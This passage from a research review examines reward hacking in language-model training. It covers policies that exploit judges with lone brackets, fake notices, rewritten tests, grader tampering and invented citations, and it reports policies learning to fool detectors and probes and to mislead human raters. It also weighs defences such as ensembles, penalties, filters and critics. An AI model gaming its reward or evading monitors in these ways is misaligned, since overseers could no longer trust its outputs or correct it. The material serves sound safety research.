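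In three of these six runs, the other exploit took off between 10 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by the end. Across all of Lyu and colleagues' experiments, every exploit that took off second had a higher acceptance rate than the first. This fits the break-even rule, because average acceptance rises towards the first exploit's rate as that exploit spreads. Exposure therefore indicates which exploit will take off first, but acceptance has more influence on which one remains at the end.

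### Blocking one exploit

In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues tested what happens when a developer removes a single exploit. They repeated runs in which an exploit had become common, but added a rule that rejected every answer of one chosen kind. The judge graded all other answers as before. The researchers recorded their predictions before training.

Two of the runs blocked the exploit that the judge accepted most often, as a developer might after testing the judge to find its worst flaw. The policy still came to favor the same exploit as in the original run, because it had tried the blocked one too rarely for that one to become common.

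In the other two runs, they blocked the winning exploit itself. Another exploit spread instead, with a delay of 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. With one judge, the new winner was the exploit with the next-highest exposure, as predicted. With the other, the predicted winner was a fake system notice that the judge accepted 30 per cent of the time, but it was accepting 26 per cent of all answers, so the notice had almost no advantage and never spread. The exploit ranked third by exposure won instead. This was the only one of the four predictions to fail, because exposure doesn't account for the reward that other answers receive.

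Removing one exploit completely therefore gave very little protection. Another judge in the same experiments, xVerify, did much better. It accepted none of the 14 exploits on more than 0.4 per cent of problems. If a policy tries an exploit in 4 per cent of its answers, such a judge rewards it at most about once every 24 steps. No exploit spread in any of the six runs with xVerify. xVerify didn't block every exploit completely, but it ensured that all of them were rarely rewarded, whereas the rule blocked one and left the other 13 unchanged.

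There were only four masked runs, and substitutes were unusually easy for the policy to find because it had already practised all 14 exploits. An ordinary policy might take much longer to find a substitute, or never find one. A more capable policy might find exploits that nobody had listed, which a rule aimed at known kinds would miss. The 12 runs with exploitation also started from only three policies, so they are not fully independent.

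The experiment also doesn't show which exploits would fool people, since no human rater would accept a lone bracket as the answer to a sum. But policies can find exploits like these without having them planted. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that repeated the same training ten times with different random seeds. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly because the policy had learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

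### Accurate judges that are easier to exploit

Lyu and colleagues' judges included two versions of the same model, one with extra training in checking answers. The version with extra training was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, at 97.9 per cent against 93.3. But it accepted a lone bracket as an answer on 63 per cent of problems, compared with 13 per cent for the other version. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs, but exploited the other in only one.

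Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, had built the trained judge and found the problem first. They trained a seven-billion-parameter policy on mathematics, using a program that compared answers by fixed rules. The program almost never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected some correct ones written in an unexpected form, so they had a language model review the rejections. On difficult cases of this kind, extra training raised the share of correct answers that this judge recognised from 49 to 62 per cent, and the share of its acceptances that were correct from 68 to 73 per cent.

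After about 450 steps with the trained judge, the policy's reward jumped while its true performance, as assessed by GPT-4o, fell steeply. The policy had begun to output single symbols and long stretches of nonsense. Even at its best, it averaged 55.6 per cent on mathematics tests, compared with 57.3 per cent for the policy with the untrained judge and 55.0 per cent for the policy with rules alone.

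The trained judge became accurate by practising on ordinary right and wrong answers, which contain few lone brackets. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish guarding against accidents from guarding against systematic attack, and a test on ordinary answers measures only how well a judge guards against accidents. Huang and colleagues measured how well the judges resist attack by sending them deliberately deceptive answers. Claims of authority fooled the trained judge 35 per cent of the time and the untrained one 22 per cent.

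The untrained judge was also vulnerable, but the policy never exploited it in Huang and colleagues' runs. They suspect that the policy was too weak to find the judge's flaws. Lyu and colleagues' results support a version of this explanation, since the same judge was exploited once a policy had learned to try the right exploits more often. A training run without exploitation may therefore show only that this particular policy did not try the exploits that work.

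A judge can be both accurate and hard to exploit. A three-billion-parameter version of xVerify was more accurate than Huang and colleagues' trained judge, and almost none of their deceptive answers fooled it. When they used it in training, its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. They attribute its resistance partly to the fact that it gives a verdict directly. The other judges write out their reasoning first, and a misleading answer can steer that reasoning. Comparing judges only on accuracy can miss this difference, since one called General-Verifier was as accurate as xVerify on ordinary answers but accepted claims of authority 22 per cent of the time.

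### What determines the attempt rate

If the attempt rate matters as much as the acceptance rate, a developer needs to know where attempts come from. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, kept the judge's flaw constant and observed when policies found it. One judge scored answers against a written list of criteria, and a second added half a point to any answer with a certain feature: particular words, a blessing, praise of the answer itself or a fixed format. For each feature, they trained a four-billion-parameter policy on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions.

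The policy began exploiting the bonus between steps 68 and 478 in six of the eight runs, and never exploited it in the other two, although the bonus was available throughout. Wang and colleagues think the feature was too rare on those two runs' tasks for the policy to discover, and that longer training might have changed the result.

How soon the policy learned an exploit depended on how the feature related to answer quality. Early in training on health questions, good answers were about as likely as poor ones to contain a blessing, and the policy was exploiting blessings by step 68. The odds of self-praise were only about half as high in good answers as in poor ones, and that exploit took until steps 460 and 478. If a feature often accompanies good answers, training makes it more common even before the policy has learned that the feature itself earns a reward. Egashira and colleagues saw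 the same effect with phrases that accompanied correct arithmetic, which spread even when they were rare at the start. This is worrying for human raters, because confidence, length and technical vocabulary also tend to accompany good answers.

An exploit can also be hard to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the words, the blessing and the self-praise at least 95 per cent of the time, but the fixed format only 66 per cent of the time. The format exploit spread much more slowly than the others. Its share of high-scoring answers took about 140 steps to grow from 20 to 30 per cent. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 points did not change this, so the policy's ability limited the exploit more than the size of the reward did.

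Attempts can also come from earlier training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle as a small programming task, with one file for the solution and another for the test that checked it. The models could edit both files, so they could solve the puzzle, change it into an easier one, or rewrite the test to accept anything. The test determined the reward, so cheating successfully earned full marks, but only two of eight models learned to cheat when trained directly.

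They next trained the other six models to imitate solutions from o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. They kept only solutions that passed the test, a common way to clean such data. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't solve a puzzle, and its cheats also passed the test, so 1.2 per cent of the 15,599 examples contained one. After this training, the models still almost never cheated. Once reinforcement learning began, two of them started to cheat within 100 steps, and at their peak they cheated in 80 to 90 per cent of their answers. The other four cheated in fewer than 20 per cent of their answers or hardly at all.

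Khalifa and colleagues trained three smaller models on 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 per cent were cheats. Every model started cheating earlier when more of the examples were cheats. In a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of cheats affected only the timing, and all three versions ended up cheating about 80 per cent of the time. The other two, both Qwen models, also cheated less at the end of the run when trained on the lowest share. One of them cheated 19 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 50 per cent at the higher shares.

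Models also varied in how susceptible they were, and nobody has identified why. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model went through the same preparation as the two models that cheated most, but its rate of cheating stayed near zero throughout. This variation limits how far any of these results generalise, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and the policies rarely had more than 32 billion parameters.

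A low attempt rate can also be temporary. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied policies that could interfere with the program that graded their code. Their early attempts failed, and the policies went back to writing ordinary solutions, which is expected if failed exploits score below average. Later the attempts returned and succeeded, most readily when ordinary solutions earned little reward. One model eventually tampered with the grader in 99.9 per cent of its answers and solved 1.2 per cent of the problems. A developer who stopped monitoring while the policies were writing ordinary solutions would have concluded that training had eliminated the exploit.

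## Training experiments that strengthen, penalise or repair the judge

A developer who finds a policy exploiting its judge can switch to a better judge, add a detector that penalises or discards suspected exploits, or find and repair the judge's flaws before training again. Any of these may end the exploitation, delay it, or push the policy towards a different exploit. A short training run can't show whether the exploitation has ended or only been delayed, so interpreting a result requires knowing how long the experiment ran.

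### Larger reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much protection a better reward model gives. Having people check the policy throughout training would have been too expensive, so the researchers instead used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. They labelled pairs of answers with the gold model, trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and optimised a policy against each proxy.

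The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted the gold score in reinforcement learning with

R = d(α − β log d).

For best-of-n sampling, a simpler method that draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, the formula was R = d(α − βd), where the constants α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

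Larger proxies and more labelled comparisons raised the peak in true quality. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. If a better reward model halves β and leaves α unchanged, best-of-n sampling can reach twice the distance before true quality declines, and the peak is twice as high. But both curves have a peak whenever β is above zero, so on these fits a better reward model postpones the decline without preventing it. Adding a KL penalty did not improve true quality at a given distance and had much the same effect as stopping early.

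### Several reward models at once

Developers can also combine several reward models and trust a high score only when they agree. If five reward models each accept an exploit 40 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all five accept it about 1 per cent of the time. That rate stays at 40 per cent if they have all learned the same flaw.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, extended the gold-judge experiment to groups of reward models. They rewarded the policy with either the lowest score in the group or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. In best-of-n sampling, this practically eliminated the decline in true quality. In reinforcement learning, it reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty prevented the decline for the length of their runs.

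Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic, concluding in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Their ensembles worked better when the reward models were pre-trained separately (pre-training is the initial training on large amounts of text) than when they differed only in later fine-tuning. Even so, policies still exploited errors that all the reward models shared.

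Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* that disagreement between two reward models was almost uncorrelated with quality among a policy's ordinary answers (−0.05). The correlation was much stronger (−0.70) among answers that another model had produced specifically to make the two disagree. Disagreement can therefore expose extreme exploits, but penalising it throughout training may mostly add noise.

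### Stronger judges of written answers

Many developers now have a general-purpose language model mark each answer against a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for that question. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models marked the policy's answers again with the same rubrics.

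| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria wrongly credited before training, medicine | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Criteria wrongly credited before training, science | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no trend |
| Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no trend |

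When the policy trained with the weak judge, its reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, this policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at its last checkpoint, so the run was too short to show whether it would peak. Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited two to four times as many criteria as the strong one, and over the course of training this rose to about seven times as many. A modest difference between judges can therefore grow once a policy trains against them. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as crediting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, in nearly the same proportions.

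The strong judge limited its own errors, but the policy exploited a weakness in the rubrics. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained policy's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include, and less than 9 per cent to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent, so even a judge that applied the rubrics perfectly would reward padding.

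The stronger judge also reduced this damage. On a seven-point scale, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the stronger one in medicine, and by 1.65 and 0.31 in science. Exploitation of the weak judge in medicine grew in much the same way when Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. But they ran each experiment only once, and their panel may miss some of the same flaws that the judges miss.

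### Deterrence by detection

Under Becker's rule, deterrence depends on the chance of punishment. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, varied that chance in training. Their four-billion-parameter policy solved programming problems, earning half a point for code that compiled and three more for passing the tests. But it could earn all 3.5 points by writing its own version of the function that ran the tests. They trained it for 400 steps, with 256 answers per step, and ran each experiment ten times. With no detector, the exploit became dominant in all ten runs.

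In the basic set-up, an answer lost three points if a detector flagged it. To simulate detectors of known accuracy, Wong and colleagues reversed a random 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the correct verdicts. They also tested two kinds of real detector: a language model that read the answer, and a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activity.

The rewards make it possible to calculate how large a penalty has to be. Suppose a detector catches a share c of exploits and wrongly flags a share w of honest answers, the policy honestly solves a share s of the problems, and the penalty is F. An exploit then earns 3.5 − cF on average, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − wF. The exploit earns less only if

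F > 3(1 − s) / (c − w).

This is Becker's rule with c − w in place of the chance of punishment, because honest answers can be punished too. The difference c − w is the detector's Youden index, which Rad and colleagues used for judges. The table applies the formula to a policy that solves 20 per cent of the problems, as this one did before training. The figures for the real detectors come from tests before training.

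| Detector | Exploits caught | Honest answers flagged | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 3.0 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 6.0 |
| Simulated, 50% accurate | 50% | 50% | No penalty is enough |
| Language model (Kimi K2.5) | 87.1% | 4.7% | 2.9 |
| Language model (Qwen3 235B) | 67.3% | 3.5% | 3.8 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 5.8 |

Runs with more accurate simulated detectors showed less exploitation and better programming, roughly as the formula suggests. The real detectors did worse than their accuracy implied. Before training, Qwen3 235B was 86 per cent accurate and the probe 76 per cent, but most runs with either ended in exploitation. The simulated detector that was 70 per cent accurate did at least as well as both.

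A real detector's errors are systematic, unlike the simulated detectors' random ones, and the policies learned to exploit them. When Qwen3 235B was the detector, 29 per cent of exploits were followed by a written explanation, compared with 5 per cent in runs without a detector. The share that printed neatly labelled test results rose from 5 to 21 per cent. Both features made exploits slightly more likely to escape detection. Over the first three runs, the detector's accuracy fell by 43 per cent. Three other language models that were not used in the training lost between 30 and 34 per cent of their accuracy on the same policies' answers. The policies had learned to present exploits in ways that fool many models, so adding a second model as a detector may help less than its separate accuracy suggests.

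More capable detectors were harder to evade. GLM 5.1 was no more accurate than Qwen3 235B before training, but it lost less accuracy during training. Policies trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4 per cent of new problems, compared with 12.7 per cent for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Testing the two detectors' accuracy beforehand would therefore have given a developer no reason to choose GLM 5.1.

Chance also affects the results. In *Steering RL Training*, an earlier study from December 2025, the same researchers ran each experiment only three times, for 200 steps. The policy learned the exploit in one of the three runs with a 90 per cent accurate detector and in none of the three with a 70 per cent accurate one. Before training, the policy tried to replace the test function in fewer than one answer in a thousand, so a few early samples could decide a run's outcome. In the run that failed, the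 detector missed several exploits around step 50, and by step 100 about a fifth of the answers were exploits. For problems the policy couldn't solve at all, the formula requires a penalty of 3.75, but the researchers used 3 and suggested raising it to 4.

### The limits of severity

Raising the penalty, which in Becker's rule can make up for a low chance of being caught, helped only up to a point in Wong and colleagues' experiments. Penalties of half the usual size did nothing to stop the exploit, and larger ones suppressed it more effectively. But when the penalty rose in proportion to the detector's suspicion, up to six points, 40 per cent of the runs collapsed. In those runs, the policy stopped solving problems and submitted code that returned its input unchanged or printed "Hello, world!". This code was the safest thing to submit because it didn't set off the detector, while honest attempts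 sometimes did.

In one run with a very sensitive probe, the policy never used the exploit. At the start of training, the probe flagged about 60 per cent of the policy's answers, all of them wrongly. During training, the policy's internal activity changed until the false alarms almost stopped. When the researchers tested the probe on exploits from other runs, its catch rate had dropped from 89 to 48 per cent. The probe would therefore have been much less likely to detect the exploit if the policy had discovered it later.

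In another of their experiments, the policy made up facts, much like the invented citations in the tenant's case. It wrote short biographies, and the judge gave too much weight to the number of facts they contained. The policy therefore invented dates, awards and institutions, and the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported fell from 23 to 11 per cent. Penalties from the first detector made no difference. With a more capable detector, a lower threshold for flagging and easier subjects, the exploit disappeared for the 200 steps of training. But the share of supported claims reached only 32 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for a policy whose judge had the right weights from the start. Wong and colleagues conclude that detectors are no substitute for designing the task and its reward carefully.

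### Discarding exploits

A developer can also discard flagged answers so that they have no influence on training. In Wong and colleagues' programming task, the exploit still took over in four runs out of ten with a filter that made no mistakes, even though no exploit was ever rewarded. In the earlier runs of 200 steps, a perfect filter had kept exploitation down to 0.9 per cent.

The filter defined the exploit narrowly, discarding only answers that both replaced the test function and failed the real tests. Answers that replaced the function but also solved the problem stayed in and earned full reward. Training therefore made replacing the function more common, including on problems that the policy couldn't solve.

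Filtering is also weaker than rejection because a discarded exploit has no effect on training, whereas rejection makes exploits rarer. In the earlier study, a perfect detector that penalised exploits kept them at about zero.

Khalifa and colleagues had more success with a filter at an earlier stage. Their policy could cheat only by editing a file, so comparing the files before and after caught every case. They penalised cheating during reinforcement learning and, separately, removed cheats from the examples that the policy had first learned to imitate. Each measure reduced cheating in their most susceptible model from most of its answers to below 20 per cent, and preserved its ability to solve the puzzles honestly. Cleaning the examples reduces how often the policy tries the exploit but does not change the judge.

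Other measures that do not change the judge can also work. When Wong and colleagues used easier programming problems and no detector, the exploit took over in 60 per cent of runs instead of all of them. The result hardly changed when they extended these runs from 400 to 800 steps, so the protection seems to have lasted in this case. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a penalty on changes in how the policy processes the prompt, which leaves the policy free to change its answers. On three tasks where ordinary training led to exploitation in up to 100 per cent of answers, this penalty kept it below 3 per cent, even though the judges were still flawed.

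### Repairing a judge before training

Developers may prefer to find the judge's flaws before the policy does. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed training agents to look for weaknesses in a reward model. A user would review the failures and add them to the training data. The paper warned that even if this worked, it might require more data than developers could afford.

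Repair is easiest when the judge is an ordinary program. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) used fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many awkward inputs to expose faults. Ray wrote deliberately faulty judges for arithmetic answers, structured commands and short programs. These accepted 83, 87 and 56 per cent, respectively, of the incorrect answers the fuzzer generated, while stricter versions accepted none.

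The command judge at first checked only that the required fields were present, and it accepted 437 of 500 bad commands. Adding a check on the tool's name reduced this to 374, and then checking the values in the fields reduced it to 187. Rejecting extra fields lowered the count to 124, rejecting duplicate fields to 62, and requiring the exact format to zero. Each check removed one class of exploit completely and left the others unchanged. In the masking runs described earlier, a policy could switch to another exploit after such a repair, so a developer may get little protection until the last check is in place.

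Ray's test of what happens under further training is weak. The learner chose among a fixed set of answer templates, with one adjustable number for each, so it couldn't invent an exploit that the fuzzer had missed. Ray also used the strict judge to decide which answers were correct, so the exploitation rate was zero by definition when that judge supplied the reward. The results for the faulty judges are more informative, because a random search found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials on arithmetic. A strict judge can also reject or fail to read good answers in an unexpected format, which makes it harder for a policy to learn from them.

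Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, applied the same idea to rubrics. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Their system, RubricArmor, has a language model write an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. A second judge, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms the defect, and another model revises the rubric to catch it. The process runs for up to seven rounds per question and stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision. The repaired rubrics were hardly any longer on average, but they identified the better of two answers 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for the originals.

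Yang and colleagues then trained three policies with the repaired rubrics. These generally did better than policies trained with other rubrics, including in comparisons that corrected for length and formatting. The researchers consider this indirect evidence of less exploitation, but they didn't measure exploitation itself. Training was also short, with three passes over 2,000 questions giving only about 47 updates. Each update used 1,024 answers, so an exploit had many chances to appear but little time to spread. In the programming task of *Steering RL Training*, the exploit took 80 to 100 updates to emerge, and Mahmoud and colleagues' policy with the weak judge didn't peak until step 200.

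Bukharin and colleagues ran the most relevant test of repairing a reward model. They trained an attacking model to write answers that the target reward model scored above average but a second reward model scored very low. These attacks succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against three leading reward models. Some of the successful answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle. The researchers added about 1,000 of the attacking model's answers to the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as better, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attacker no longer succeeded.

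Bukharin and colleagues then trained policies against the repaired reward models, and training could run for three times as many steps as with conventional ones before exploitation appeared. They call this duration the only reliable measure so far of a reward model's robustness. It is a work factor measured in training steps, and a threefold increase is substantial. The result shows only that this attacker could no longer find exploits in the repaired reward models, not that none remained.

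The method can miss answers that fool both reward models, because the attacker earns nothing for finding them. To avoid the expense of human review, Bukharin and colleagues assumed that an answer is bad if the second reward model scores it low enough. That assumption works for missing punctuation, but if both reward models were trained on the judgments of people who believe invented citations, both will score the citations highly and the attacker won't be rewarded for producing them. Similarly, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that when a judge and a policy adapt to each other, they often settle on shared blind spots instead of eliminating them.

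## Human raters with critiques, training and time

The judges in those experiments were programs and models, which can score a policy's answers throughout training. Human raters are too slow and expensive for that, so researchers have mostly tested them outside training, measuring how often they accept a bad output with and without help. A developer also needs to know whether that rate stays the same once a policy has trained against the raters.

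Almost all the evidence on critiques, practice and time comes from *fixed-sample* studies, in which raters judge outputs that nobody has optimised against them. In an *optimised-against* study, a policy first trains on the raters' judgements, or on something that imitates them, and the raters then judge its outputs.

### Raters before and after training

Wen and colleagues studied how training affects unaided raters. In their question-answering task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests on it. The researchers had dismissed 20 other candidates, many for careless or uncritical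 work.

For question answering, the researchers trained one policy on a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and another on a reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. Raters in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program, so this reward approximated how they tested programs.

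| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' errors, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The policies' correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only tasks that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which tasks it failed. A rater guessing at random would accept half of the wrong answers, so the question-answering raters ended up doing worse than chance on them. The raters did not put in less effort. The question-answering raters used the full three minutes both times, and the programming raters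 spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540).

The trained policies invented quotations and statistics that raters found more convincing than those the untrained policy invented. The trained policies also wrote more tangled programs, so raters relied on tests instead of reading the code. One faulty program passed all four of its rater's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and raters' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less.

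Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the question-answering experiment. The reward models never received the passage, and the policy received only its opening, which by GPT-4o's assessment was too little to determine the answer in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy learned to choose the same letter about 98 per cent of the time. They then gave the policy and reward models the full passage and switched to a newer policy model that reasoned before answering. With these changes, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. In the programming task, the original code had truncated about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on answer length may have encouraged dense programs.

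Given this criticism, the study provides little evidence of how often ordinary preference training produces a misleading policy. A policy that can't find the right answer can raise its reward only by arguing better, which is an extreme case of the hard tasks on which exploits spread most easily. But the human raters did have the whole passage, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation. The study's acceptance rates are still the best available measurement of how often unaided people accept wrong answers once a policy has learned to persuade.

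### What critiques catch

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked raters to list the flaws in short summaries of stories and articles. In some summaries, the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. Raters working alone found it 27 per cent of the time, while raters who also saw up to eight critiques from a language model found it 45 per cent of the time. No rater had a time limit, but even those who saw critiques missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

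The people who wrote the misleading summaries considered 71 per cent of the aided raters' criticisms valid, compared with 73 per cent of the unaided raters'. Aided raters wrote more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Critiques also made raters harsher towards the model's ordinary summaries. The share they criticised rose from 54 to 78 per cent, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Some of that harshness was probably deserved, but critiques put an exploit at a disadvantage only if they lower its rating more than those of competing answers.

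Saunders and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but people found their summaries harder to fault. The researchers saw no clear sign that the models were getting better at explaining the flaws they could detect. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) instead trains a model to write solutions that a weaker judge can check. On school mathematics, there was a trade-off between how well the model performed and how easy its solutions were to check.

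In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a critic of computer code, CriticGPT, mostly on programs in which contractors had inserted subtle bugs. The contractors were supposed to check that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts, so these bugs were harder to find than most natural mistakes. CriticGPT caught substantially more of them than contractors reviewing the code alone. Those reviewers typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

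The critic also invented bugs much more often than people did. Contractors who started from its critiques deleted some of the false claims. Their reviews were about as thorough as the critic's and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than reviews by contractors without help.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. In 24 per cent of the cases where the critic reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique found that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6 per cent of the answers rated flawless. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24 per cent covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem. But they show that some bad answers had entered the training data with top marks from a human rater.

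### Practice and newer forms of help

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, followed a pool of online raters who checked single sentences from a chatbot's answers for factual accuracy. The average unaided rater was right 75.1 per cent of the time in the first wave. In a later wave, after the pool had practised, this rose to 82.7 per cent, which still left about one judgement in six wrong. The study had no comparison group without practice, so other differences between the waves may have contributed to the improvement.

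The researchers also tested nine kinds of help from an AI fact-checker on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. Unaided raters judged 69.3 per cent of these correctly. Raters who saw search results and quoted evidence reached 73.3 per cent, and no other kind of help produced a reliable improvement. When raters also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, they did better if the verdict was right and worse if it was wrong.

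The benefits of practice and help did not add together. In the later wave, the quoted evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and seeing the full reasoning, verdict and confidence score made raters less accurate than they were working alone. A developer who has measured how much critiques help new raters can't assume that they will help trained raters as much.

People also followed wrong advice in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). With one form of assistance, 77 per cent of participants adopted the AI's suggestion when it was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right, but the 5.3-point rise on those it got wrong could have been chance. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people judged debates in which models defended opposing answers. About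 half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 per cent, but only to 57.6 per cent.

A more encouraging result comes from a task with clear requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that helped people decide whether court cases met the conditions for a default judgment. Reviewers with the assistant rejected nine percentage points more of the invalid cases, accepted nine points more of the valid ones, and worked faster. The assistant had therefore made them better at telling valid cases from invalid ones, not just more suspicious.

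### The critic as part of the judge

Once raters use a critic, the judge that the policy faces is the rater and the critic together. An output that keeps the critic quiet may also reassure the rater. Suppose a critic flags 90 per cent of invented citations, and raters accept 5 per cent of the flagged ones but 60 per cent of those the critic passes over. Overall acceptance is then

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%.

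If the policy learns in training to write citations that the critic flags only 20 per cent of the time, the raters' acceptance rate rises to 49 per cent, although neither the critic nor the raters have changed. The critic has made the raters easier to exploit if they would have accepted only 40 per cent without it.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found signs of this dependence in language-model judges. In each of the five pairs of models they tested, the stronger model both answered and criticised, and the weaker one judged. In three pairs, debate with a critic lowered the judge's acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 points compared with hearing only the model that defended the answer. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit. The judges became about as accurate as the critics, within three points on a combined measure, so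 they probably adopted many of the critics' mistakes too. The critics erred mostly by endorsing wrong answers rather than by inventing objections.

In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and debate didn't help. The judges also checked less of the work themselves when they had a critic. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed for one pair, the judges had worked through the problem themselves in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. Instead, they treated the critique as testimony and summarised it. Human raters may do the same when short of time.

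Raters can correct a critic only if they notice its errors and act on them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed the output of an AI judge of teaching videos, in which the researchers had planted mistakes. The experts caught 44 per cent of these and raised false alarms on 10 per cent of the correct outputs. They changed their own ratings only 21 per cent of the time when the output contained a planted mistake, compared with 17 per cent when it was correct. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says raters may struggle to judge whether a critique is accurate, and suggests using more AI assistance to critique the critique. That would help if the second critic made different mistakes from the first, but the policy would then train against the second critic too.

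Some flaws may escape every available critic. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI reviewers. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, so combining critics helps, as combining reward models does when they make different errors. In all seven cases they missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of adding a mistake. A policy trained against these critics could learn to leave out whatever counts against its answer. In the tenant's case, it might cite a real housing act and omit the exception that applies to her.

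*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) gives some idea of how badly this can go, using a different kind of critic, a network that estimated whether an answer would succeed. When the critic was left fixed, its score for the policy's answers rose from about 3 to more than 80, while the share that succeeded fell from 78 per cent to zero. A better fixed critic didn't prevent this, but retraining the critic after every update kept its estimates realistic.

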